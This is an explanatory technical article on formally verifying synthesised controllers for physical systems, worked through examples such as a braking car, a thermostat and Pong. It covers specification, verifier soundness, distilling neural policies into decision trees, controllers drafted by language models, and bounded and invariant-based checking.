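# Formal verification of synthesised programs for safety-critical control, and its limits

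## What a proof about a controller needs: a program, a model and a property

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precisely written requirement. It has succeeded with operating system kernels and cryptographic protocols, where the requirement concerns only what the program computes. Programs that drive cars, regulate chemical plants or fly aircraft are harder to judge, because the same line of code can be safe in one vehicle and dangerous in another with weaker brakes. A proof about such a program therefore needs the program itself, a model (equations and bounds that stand in for the machine and its surroundings) and a property (the exact statement to prove).

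Engineers once wrote all of these programs by hand. Today an algorithm can compute one from a written requirement, a learning method can train a neural network and then a simpler program that imitates it, and a language model can draft one from a description. Programs produced in these ways are called "synthesised". A proof has to show the same thing wherever the program came from, but a synthesised program may have no designer who can explain why it should work.

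### The closed loop

A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and chooses an action. Engineers call the physical system the plant, which could be a car, a pendulum or an aircraft. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) call the controller a policy. Each action changes the plant's state, which the controller then reads again, so the two form a closed loop. A slightly wrong steering command does little harm by itself, but it puts the car in a state where the next command may be worse, so a proof has to cover whole runs instead of single decisions.

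Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop as

x_next = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ

Here x is the state, F(x) is the rate at which the plant would change if left alone, u(x) is the controller's output, B describes how that output acts on the plant, and δ is the length of the time step. The term e is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The model specifies only a set E of admissible values for e, so one state has many possible successors, and a proof must cover all of them.

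Two more choices complete the statement. The initial set I contains the states from which a run may start, and the horizon T is the number of steps, or the length of time, that the proof covers. Every guarantee about a controller then has the same general form:

For every initial state in I and every sequence of disturbances from E, the run that this program produces in this model satisfies the property φ up to the horizon T.

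*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this form to compare methods for learned robot controllers. It sorts the methods mainly by how complicated φ may be, since richer properties usually require stronger assumptions or smaller systems. The horizon may be infinite. Changing the horizon or the set of disturbances changes the theorem, so a guarantee for five seconds and a guarantee for all future time are different theorems about the same car.

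### A braking car

A small example makes the ingredients concrete. A car drives towards a fixed obstacle. Its state consists of the distance d from bumper to obstacle, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. Every 0.1 s the controller picks an acceleration a, which is either a value between 0 and 2 m/s² or full braking at −6 m/s². Between decisions the car moves according to

d′ = −v, v′ = a, with v ≥ 0

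where the prime denotes the rate of change. The gap shrinks at the speed of the car, the speed changes at the chosen rate, and the car never rolls backwards. Over a full cycle in which the car does not come to a halt, this works out as d_next = d − 0.1v − 0.005a and v_next = v + 0.1a. At 20 m/s under full braking, for instance, the car covers 1.97 m in one cycle and slows to 19.4 m/s.

That number restricts the initial set. A car that starts at 20 m/s with 1 m to spare will crash whatever its program does, so no proof can succeed if the initial set includes this start. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) study an automated-driving function that must stop for stationary obstacles, with the car starting at rest somewhere before the obstacle. The braking car has the same kind of initial set: v = 0 and d > 0. The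 property to prove is that d > 0 at every moment, with no time limit.

Differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion, can express all of this in one formula:

v = 0 ∧ d > 0 → [(ctrl; t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ 0.1})∗] d > 0

The initial set is to the left of the arrow (∧ means "and"). The program is ctrl. The curly brackets hold the equations of motion, and the conditions after the & limit how long and how far the motion may continue, with t as a clock. The star means the whole sequence repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible execution". KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, checks proofs of such formulas.

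The motion may end at any instant up to 0.1 s, so the formula covers the moments between decisions as well as the decisions themselves. It also covers a controller that sometimes runs early, as Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) point out in their tutorial *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*. The step equation of Akinwande and colleagues describes the state only at clock ticks, so a guarantee built on it does not cover what happens between them.

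The program has the form "if C(d, v), then choose a between 0 and 2, otherwise set a to −6". Whether the car is safe depends entirely on the test C, and finding a correct C takes an argument about stopping distances. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives a nearly identical model of a car approaching a stop sign, but with letters in place of the numbers, using A for the maximum acceleration, b for the braking and ε for the cycle time. A proof in letters holds for every car whose values meet the stated conditions, including the car here, with A = 2, b = 6 and ε = 0.1.

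The model of the braking car assumes the following:

- The road is straight and level, there is no wind, and the car stays in its lane.
- The obstacle is there from the start and never moves.
- The sensors report d and v exactly and without delay.
- The controller decides at least once every 0.1 s, and its computation takes no time.
- Engine and brakes respond instantly, so that the acceleration jumps to the chosen value.
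- Full braking always gives exactly 6 m/s², whatever the tyres, the load or the weather.
- The computer calculates with real numbers and never rounds.

Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind most proofs of this kind: that the system has correct information about the relevant state of the world, that the designer knows what every agent might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. The braking-car example stipulates all three. Modellers can loosen many such assumptions. They can model a computing delay as extra motion before the new action takes effect, and replace an exact braking figure with a range. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, loosen several assumptions for a car on a single highway lane. Their model includes a second car that speeds up and slows down within limits, a braking force that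 varies between two bounds, and a reaction time that can vary between cycles up to a maximum. They still assume a straight lane and cars that never reverse. They also found that the simulator supplied for training the neural controllers did not match the written specification, and their analysis of two trained networks found numerous counterexamples. A wet road on which the brakes deliver 3 m/s² would likewise put the braking car outside its model.

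Some modelling mistakes are more dangerous because they make a proof too easy. Selvaraj and colleagues analyse two. In one, the model picks a new obstacle position in every cycle, subject only to the condition that the car can still stop in time. A controller that never brakes can then be proved safe, because the obstacle keeps moving out of its way. Fixing the obstacle's position, as the braking example does, prevents this. The other mistake is to make assumptions so strong that they exclude every run in which the controller has to act. For example, if someone adds d > 0 to the conditions after the & in the formula above, the model no longer contains any collisions. KeYmaera X will then accept a valid proof that a car which always accelerates is safe, although the theorem is worthless.

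### Kinds of property

The requirement d > 0 is an example of staying in a safe set. If A is the set of unsafe states and xₜ the state at time t, the general formula is

for all t ≤ T: xₜ ∉ A

Such a property has an obvious weakness. A car that stands still with its brakes on satisfies d > 0 for ever. To exclude useless controllers of this sort, engineers often add a goal set G and ask for reaching while avoiding:

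for some t ≤ T: xₜ ∈ G, and for all t ≤ T: xₜ ∉ A

A drone that must arrive at a landing pad within 30 seconds without touching a wall has a requirement of this kind. When there are disturbances such as wind, the arrival part can be stated more or less strictly. Akinwande and colleagues require, for each start, a single time step at which all the states that the disturbances could have produced lie in G. A drone that always crosses the pad, but earlier or later depending on the wind, can fail this version. A much weaker version uses the "diamond" operator of differential dynamic logic, which *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) explains. A diamond formula is true when at least one execution reaches the goal, so if the wind is part of the execution, the formula can hold even for a drone that arrives only in favourable wind.

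Stability concerns the return to a target state after a small push. With the target at zero, the usual definition is

for every r > 0 there is an s > 0 such that |x₀| < s implies |xₜ| < r for all t ≥ 0, and xₜ → 0

Stability means that a run that starts close enough to the target stays close and eventually settles there. The standard example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, which should come back upright after a nudge. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. One task required the programs to certify that a neural controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor was stable within a stated region around the target. The benchmark's designers replaced the true equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a successful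 proof holds for that approximation.

Some requirements set a time limit on a reaction. Signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities over time, expresses a response within a deadline as

□(p → ◇[0,b] q)

where □ means "always" and ◇[0,b] means "at some moment within the next b seconds". If p is "the boiler pressure is at least 8 bar", q is "the relief valve is open" and b is 2, the formula requires the valve to be open at some point within two seconds of any moment of high pressure. The basic statements in this logic compare a quantity with a threshold, and as Manganaris and colleagues point out, the logic can also assign each run a number for how far it meets or misses the formula, which learning algorithms can use as a score.

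Local robustness differs from all of these, because it involves neither a plant nor the passage of time. It is a property of a classifier, such as a network that recognises traffic signs, near one particular input a:

for all x with ‖x − a‖ ≤ r: class(x) = class(a)

For a photograph of a stop sign, robustness could mean that the network's label stays the same when the brightness of each pixel changes by at most one step on a scale of 255. The definition in Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), *No Soundness in the Real World*, compares the label for the changed image with the label that the network itself gives the original. A network that mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign can therefore still be robust at that photograph. Even when the label is right, robustness does not establish that the car stops. That is a closed-loop property, and proving it also requires a model of the car.

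### Proved, counterexample, unknown

Once the program, model and property are fixed, a verification tool searches for a proof and reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the tool could not decide. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A verifier can easily have one of these qualities without the other. One that always returns "unknown" is sound but incomplete. One that searches for a violation for an hour and returns "true" if it finds none is complete, because a true property has no violations, but it is unsound, because it may miss a violation that takes longer to find. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous controller, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort on a safe controller.

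Most practical tools are sound by design but incomplete. They replace the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler, larger set, called an over-approximation, and check the property on that. For example, suppose a program computes x − x for an input x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the result never exceeds 0.5. The true result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only lower and upper bounds treats the two occurrences of x as independent, obtains a range from −1 to 1, and has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, likewise describes this "don't know" state as one where the bounds are too loose to prove something true.

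The remedy is to divide the problem. If the tool treats x from 0 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 1 separately, each half gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the proof goes through. This strategy, called branch and bound, can restore completeness for some classes of network if the tool has enough time. But each split adds subproblems, and the tool often runs out of time. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) gives computational limits as the reason work on neural controllers often uses sound but incomplete methods, even where an exact formulation exists.

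A counterexample is the easiest of the three results to check. For a closed loop, it consists of a start state and a sequence of disturbances, which anyone can replay. When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that produces the violation when they run the network on it. The 2025 scoring also penalised false verdicts heavily. Kaulen and colleagues report 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and a deduction of 150 points for a wrong result.

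A false claim of proof is much harder to catch, because usually nobody knows the right verdict in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 neural networks built to violate the properties being checked, with counterexamples that are hard to find. Any verifier that reports a proof of one of these properties must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took first and second place in VNN-COMP 2025. Even when a verifier's algorithm has been proved sound, the program that implements it can still contain mistakes.

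### Test results as evidence

Many synthesised controllers are trained to perform well on average, and developers naturally judge them by their score. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) gave an early demonstration that a perfect score can guarantee little. The paper introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests on the state) to imitate a neural network. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, the network averaged the maximum reward of 250 over 50 runs, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Verification then found a counterexample in less than five seconds, which the researchers traced to a region of states where the tree chose a plainly bad action. The paper also describes a controller for balancing a pole on a cart that earned a perfect reward but was not stable. More testing of the same kind would not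 have helped, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height.

The braking car can fail in the first of these ways if its rule is "accelerate at 2 m/s² while d > 10, otherwise brake". If it starts from rest at any distance up to 35 m from the obstacle, it stops in time. From 35 m, it reaches 10 m/s when the gap is down to 10 m, then needs a little over 8 m to stop. Ten thousand random tests in this range would all pass. But if the car starts from rest at 200 m, it accelerates for 13.8 seconds, begins to brake at 27.6 m/s with less than 10 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 25 m/s. The initial set v = 0 and d > 0 includes that start, so a sound verifier could not report this rule as safe.

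Testers can search for failures deliberately instead of drawing cases at random. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification and describe how to use simulation to look for disturbances that cause one. Manganaris and colleagues call the deliberate search for counterexamples falsification, and note that finding none does not guarantee correctness. A search directed at long approaches would quickly have found the crash from 200 m. Track tests also have an advantage that no proof in a model can match, because they use real tyres, brakes and road surfaces and so will expose a car whose brakes deliver less than 6 m/s².

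## Obtaining a program that a verifier can handle

The form of a controller can determine whether a verifier finishes. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the 2018 paper on VIPER, reports how long it took to compute how far a state in the video game Atari Pong could change before the controller would pick a different action. For a decision tree, this took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour.

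Network verifiers have become much faster since then, but the cause of the difference remains. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own formula for the output. In a decision tree, each leaf gives one action, and the tests on the path to it define a box in the state space, so a verifier has 100 boxes to check for a tree with 100 leaves.

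The methods for obtaining a checkable program require different inputs. Imitating a network requires a good network, training or searching for a simple program directly requires a simulator, and computing a program from a specification requires a mathematical model of the plant. A language model can start from a description, though in practice it also needs feedback from a simulator on what went wrong.

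### Distilling a network

Training a simpler program to imitate a network, as VIPER does, is called distillation. The obvious way to do it is to record the network's runs and train the tree on the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these take the plant to states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER avoids this by collecting examples from the tree's own runs:

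1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. Train a new tree on this set and return to step 1.

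After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For Atari Pong, the researchers used 80 rounds of 10 runs each.

Most of this comes from an older imitation method called DAGGER. VIPER's addition is the weight in step 4:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the network follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action once in s. If the network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

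Suppose the braking car earns one point for every 0.1 s cycle without a crash, with 100 cycles to go, and a well-trained network drives it. At 20 m/s and 200 m from the obstacle, the car can accelerate or brake in this cycle and still avoid a crash. Both actions are worth 100 points, so the weight is 0. At 20 m/s and 34 m, braking stops the car with 0.67 m to spare. If the car accelerates for one cycle instead, it is 31.99 m away at 20.2 m/s and needs 34 m to stop, so it crashes after about 26 cycles. The weight is therefore about 74. Because a tree has a limited number of tests, the weights direct them to states where the choice of action determines the outcome.

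Counting mistakes without weighting them can favour the worse controller. The VIPER paper gives a small example in which one policy disagrees with the expert on a tiny share of steps and earns no reward, while another disagrees on a large share and earns almost the full reward. It also proves that, with weighting, the bound on reward lost to imitation errors grows in proportion to the length of a run if the copy is accurate in critical states, whereas the bound for DAGGER can grow with the square of the length. The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm, because tree training does not meet all of the theorem's conditions.

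In the 2018 experiments, the weighting made trees much smaller. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and unweighted imitation needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 and unweighted imitation needed 3,459. The larger trees also took longer to analyse, at 36 to 40 seconds per state instead of under 3. Harder tasks needed far more nodes. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 9,757 nodes and achieved a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The half-cheetah experiment measured only the tree's performance on the task.

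The weights measure lost reward, so dangerous states get high weights only if the reward penalises danger. A tree distilled from a network that earned its reward unsafely will probably copy the unsafe behaviour.

### The gap between the network and its copy

A proof about a distilled tree covers the runs that the tree produces. It does not extend to the network, which is a different program, even if the two agree on most decisions. Suppose a verifier has proved a tree safe for the braking car, and the car starts from rest 134 m from the obstacle. The tree accelerates for 100 cycles, reaches 20 m/s with 34 m left, and brakes. If the network does the same but accelerates for one extra cycle, it agrees with the tree on more than 99% of its decisions and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

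The tree and the network can fail in different cases. The counterexample that the VIPER researchers found in their tree for simplified Pong did not affect the original network, but they could not tell whether the network had others. The simplest solution is to run the tree and discard the network. The network then serves only to train the tree, so its mistakes do not invalidate a proof about the tree.

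Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, claim that safety properties verified on decision trees transfer to the neural networks the trees were distilled from. They trained teams of simulated drones to exchange messages while capturing three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They then distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests and translated the trees into models for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events. In a team of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of the validation examples. PRISM computed a 0.3% probability of a collision during a 200-step episode, below the chosen limit of 1%. Of 18 properties, 16 met their thresholds, including all five on safety.

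The paper includes a mathematical bound on the transfer. If the tree causes a collision with probability p, disagrees with the network on a share ε of states, and an episode lasts H steps, then the network's collision probability is at most

p + H·ε

The two programs can diverge at each step, and the bound assumes that every divergence ends in a collision. Here it comes to 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, as Farooq and Iqbal themselves say. For the bound to fall below the 1% limit, the programs would have to disagree on no more than about one state in 29,000, which is too rare to measure reliably with their 20,000 validation examples.

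The claim of transfer therefore rests on simulation. In 10,000 episodes with the original networks, 0.2% ended in a collision, and the three safety figures that the paper compares were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' figures. The chance of capturing all three targets differed more, at 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. This is good test evidence about the networks for drones that start at random positions on this grid, but it would be just as good without the trees, so verifying the trees adds no guarantee about the networks.

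Even for the trees, the 0.3% is an estimate. PRISM analyses collisions between two drones at a time, using a model that estimates the other drones' behaviour from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim provably conservative bounds. They also calculate that, with seven drones, errors in these estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points. This is above the 1% limit, although they describe the total as still well below it.

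A proof can carry over from the tree to the network if the two compute exactly the same function. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks into such trees. For example, a tiny network for the braking car might have one hidden unit, h = max(0, d − 2v), and accelerate if h > 5 and brake otherwise. The tree first tests whether d − 2v > 0. If not, h is 0 and the car brakes. If so, h equals d − 2v, and a second test, d − 2v > 5, determines whether the car accelerates or brakes. The algorithm handles larger networks the same way, unit by unit, and leaves out branches that no state can reach.

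Any theorem about the converted tree is also a theorem about the network, so the network can stay in the vehicle. Chang and colleagues report that verification ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. Both problems are small, with two and four state variables respectively. An exact tree has to reproduce every detail of the network, whereas a distilled tree can drop details that do not affect performance. The exact tree's tests also mix all the state variables, so its leaves are not simple boxes.

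### Training or searching for a small program

Training the tree directly also removes the mismatch, because there is no network to imitate. This is difficult because most learning algorithms make many tiny adjustments and follow the ones that help, whereas a tiny change to a threshold in a tree usually changes nothing and occasionally flips an action. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) address this with SYMPOL, a method presented in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The tree uses ordinary yes-or-no tests whenever it acts, and the algorithm treats these tests as if they were smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the thresholds. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished controller.

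SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while the distilled trees averaged 292. The table compares the average rewards of both kinds of tree and of neural networks. Higher is better.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

The distilled trees come from a simpler method related to VIPER, and Marton and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well for small trees. Direct training clearly helps, but on LunarLander, where the controller must land a spacecraft, the network still performs far better. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not suit tasks with physical relationships, and the braking car shows one reason why. Its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so the boundary between "accelerate" and "brake" is a curve,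 and a tree that tests d and v separately can only approximate it with a staircase.

Marton and colleagues wanted trees that people can read, and they did not verify them. In a grid world with lava, one tree solved the task every time, but reading it showed that it contained only rules for following the wall and avoiding the lava. When the researchers moved the goal, the controller got stuck.

*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) replaces training with an exhaustive search. The user supplies a simulator, a set of start states and a grid of allowed thresholds, and the algorithm finds the tree that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. A tree of fixed shape with three tests, each chosen from 100 candidates, and four leaves, each assigned one of two actions, has 100³ × 2⁴ = 16 million possible versions. The algorithm uses runs it has already simulated to skip many of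 them. Suppose the braking car accelerates while d > 10 and reads 12.1 m in one cycle and 9.6 m in the next. Every threshold between those readings would have produced the same run, so the algorithm doesn't try them. The search guarantees the best tree on the grid only for the given start states, so a safety proof for a whole initial set still requires a model and a verifier.

### Computing a controller from a specification

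If a model exists, an algorithm can compute a controller that is safe by construction. The tool Uppaal Stratego treats the task as a game against the surroundings. In an example from *SOS* (2019), a car must always stay at least 5 m behind the car in front. For every state, the tool computes all the accelerations that keep the car safe whatever the other driver does. A learning algorithm then chooses among these to keep the gap small. The calculation uses whole-number states, and error bounds extend the guarantee to the values and moments in between.

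The result was a list of almost 6 million entries, too long for a small on-board computer. The researchers stored the same strategy as a tree with 2,713 nodes, which they could export as nested if-statements. A standard tree-learning algorithm would have lost the safety guarantee. If a leaf covers ten states, and one acceleration is safe in all ten but another in only eight, a standard algorithm goes by the majority and allows both, so the second can cause a crash in the remaining two states. The researchers' method allows an action only if it is safe in every state of the leaf. It can also merge leaves that share a safe action, which makes the tree smaller and the driving more cautious. With a tree of 1,247 nodes, for instance, the car kept a larger gap than necessary but was still safe. Using tests based on the physics of braking, the researchers reduced the tree to 25 nodes. A later tool,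 dtControl, is designed to convert such tables into trees.

However, the algorithm needs a model and a list of states, and the list grows rapidly with every extra variable. Linear plants can avoid the list. If the plant follows x′ = Ax + Bu plus a disturbance, a solver can look for a matrix K such that the rule u = Kx has certified properties. Someone still has to turn the customer's requirements into numbers for the solver. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for this step. The paper's system, S2C, reads a request such as "settling time under 3s with strong disturbance rejection" and sets two targets. The first is a limit γ on how much disturbances are amplified. With γ = 0.5, the output is at most half as large as the disturbance, with both measured over the whole run. The second is a decay rate α = 3.9 / Tₛ, where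 Tₛ is the requested settling time. For 3 seconds, α is 1.3, and a deviation that decays at this rate shrinks to e^(−3.9), or about 2%, of its original size in that time.

S2C produced stabilising controllers for all 14 test plants, which had between two and four state variables, while a single call to the solver succeeded on 57% of them. The comparison somewhat favours S2C, because its agents may relax a target that turns out to be unattainable. Users therefore need to compare the certified numbers with what they asked for. S2C checks overshoot only in 50 simulated runs, so the certificate does not cover it. The system failed more often when Li and colleagues used weaker language models. Dividing the work between language models and a solver is still sensible, because a weak model cannot make the solver certify a false bound. It can still misread the request, in which case the certificate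 will be for the wrong requirement.

### Controllers written by language models

Language models can also write the controller itself. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, by then an old model, to write Python programs for LunarLander. Their method keeps a population of ten programs, scores each one on ten landings, and gives the better ones back to the model with statistics on how they failed. After about 200 calls to the model, the best program was 59 lines long and landed successfully 70% of the time. A network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, landed successfully 60% of the time, a difference of one landing if these rates also come from ten landings each. The network had the higher average reward, 214 against 144.

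The program is easy to follow. It fires the main engine when the craft descends faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at medium altitude or 0.2 near the ground, and uses the side engines to correct tilt and drift. The published excerpt is in effect a decision tree written as if-statements, so methods for verifying trees should apply to it. Guo and colleagues say that such code can be formally verified, but they do not attempt it. The property "every landing succeeds" would not hold, since three landings in ten fail. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) describes a similar method in which the language model also receives visual feedback on how its programs behave, and reports results comparable to PPO on two control tasks.

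*BarrierBench* (2025) uses a language model to propose a controller together with a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states that the controlled system can reach from the unsafe ones. The framework tests the pair on sample points to eliminate bad proposals quickly, then runs a formal check. If the check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. The model's proposals don't need to be reliable, because the framework accepts a pair only after it passes the formal check.

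All of these methods use the language model only before the controller runs. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems that keep using it during operation. They recommend using it as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits while a fast, certified controller keeps the plant stable. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such systems the central open problem of the field.

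### How the form of a program limits the checks

Wherever a program comes from, its form determines which tools can analyse it.

| Form of the program | What makes a check possible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Table with one action per state | A tool can go through the entries one by one | The table grows rapidly with each variable, and values between entries need a separate argument |
| Tree with a fixed action at each leaf | Within a leaf, only the plant's equations matter | A long run can pass through many leaves in many different orders |
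| Piecewise linear rule, including ReLU networks | Each piece turns into linear inequalities, which SMT solvers (programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied) handle well | The number of pieces can be enormous |
| Polynomial | A tool can prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares | The cost rises steeply with the degree and the number of variables |
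| Code with loops | A statement that holds on every pass covers any number of passes | Someone has to find that statement and show that the loop ends |

A program that one verification tool can handle may not work with another. Farooq and Iqbal also trained trees for drones that exchange continuous signals instead of messages from a fixed list. These trees imitated their networks fairly well, but the researchers could not translate them for PRISM, which needs a finite number of states.

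The verifier must also be able to handle the equations that describe the plant. The cart-pole controller in the VIPER paper is a decision tree with only three nodes, but the cart and pole's equations of motion contain sines and cosines. The paper replaces these equations with a linear approximation to check that the pole stays up for ten steps, and with a polynomial one to check stability. Atari Pong had no equations available, so the paper checks only local robustness there.

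## Checking every run up to a fixed time

The closed-loop question is easier to answer with a time limit. The task is then to check whether the plant, starting anywhere in the initial set, can do something forbidden within, say, the next 200 steps. Unlike testing, which covers only the starting states somebody tries, verification must cover all of them, and there are infinitely many because distances, speeds and angles vary continuously.

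Verifiers have two main ways to check every run up to a fixed time. One is to write the whole run as a single logical formula and use a solver to check whether any values make the run go wrong. The other is to start from the full set of initial states and compute, step by step, the set of states the plant could be in. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe both in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and note that the most mature tools for learned controllers check one decision at a time rather than a whole run. For example, they check whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose to drive forward.

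### One formula for the whole run

Consider a room with an electric heater. At every step a thermostat reads the temperature T and switches the heater on if T is 20 °C or lower. The temperature then changes according to

T_next = 0.9T + 1 + h, with h = 2 if T ≤ 20 and h = 0 otherwise

With the heater always off, the room would cool towards 10 °C, and with it always on, the room would warm towards 30 °C. The property is that a room that starts between 19 and 21 °C stays in that band for three steps. A verifier gives the temperature at each step its own variable, T₀ to T₃, and joins three conditions:

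- The start: 19 ≤ T₀ ≤ 21.
- The loop, for each t from 1 to 3: (Tₜ₋₁ ≤ 20 ∧ Tₜ = 0.9Tₜ₋₁ + 3) ∨ (Tₜ₋₁ > 20 ∧ Tₜ = 0.9Tₜ₋₁ + 1), where ∨ means "or".
- A violation: at least one of T₁, T₂ and T₃ is below 19 or above 21.

An SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy all of these together. Any values it finds are a counterexample, giving the starting temperature and the run that follows. If it shows that no such values exist, as it does here, the property holds for three steps.

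Engineers call this unrolling, because the formula contains one copy of the loop for every step. The technique goes back to 1999, when Biere, Cimatti and colleagues showed in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* how solvers for Boolean formulas could replace binary decision diagrams, an older data structure that could outgrow a computer's memory.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* applies unrolling to the 31-node tree that played simplified Pong perfectly in tests. The game has one paddle, at the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The ball bounces off the other three sides without losing speed, and the player loses if the ball misses the paddle and reaches the bottom. The state is five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. Within each region of the state space, the game and the tree together follow a linear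 rule, so the formula has the same kinds of parts as the heater's.

The researchers wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts, but a formula can cover only a finite number of steps. They therefore set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which is twice the screen's height divided by the lowest vertical speed they allowed, 1 unit per step. The ball returns only if the paddle hits it. Once it is back in the upper half, the same argument applies to every later round trip.

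The SMT solver Z3 found that the statement was false. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate from side to side and miss it. One repair added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the region where the problem began. Another lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the tree never loses. The second repair changes the plant and leaves the program alone, so its proof applies to an easier game.

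The paper's proof for the pole on a cart is much weaker. It covers ten steps, whereas the same task ran for 200 steps in tests. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds for initial states in which the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity all lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof uses a linear approximation of the motion, which is good while the pole is nearly upright, but it includes no margin for the approximation's error. The researchers suggest that upper and lower linear bounds on the true motion could account for this error.

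The formula grows with the horizon. The heater is either on or off at each step, so there are 8 possible sequences for three steps and more than 10⁶⁰ for 200. A solver rules out most sequences without trying each one, but it can still fail on a long run.

### Following a set of states

The second method can prove the heater's property by hand. Start with the interval [19, 21]. The thermostat treats temperatures up to 20 differently from higher ones, so split the interval there and apply the right equation to each part:

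- From [19, 20] the heater is on, and 0.9T + 3 gives [20.1, 21].
- From (20, 21] the heater is off, and 0.9T + 1 gives (19, 19.9]. (The round bracket means that the interval leaves out that end point.)

Both results lie inside [19, 21], so the next step also starts inside this band. The same calculation then applies at every later step, and the temperature stays in the band forever. A set that the closed loop never leaves is called an invariant.

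Suppose that draughts can add or remove up to 0.2 degrees per step. The two parts of the old band then lead to [19.9, 21.2] and (18.8, 20.1], so the band fails. The failure is real, because a room at exactly 20 °C can reach 21.2 °C with the heater on and a warm draught. Widening the band by 0.2 degrees at each end fixes this. From [18.8, 20] the temperature goes to [19.72, 21.2], and from (20, 21.2] it goes to (18.8, 20.28], so a room that starts in [18.8, 21.2] stays there for ever.

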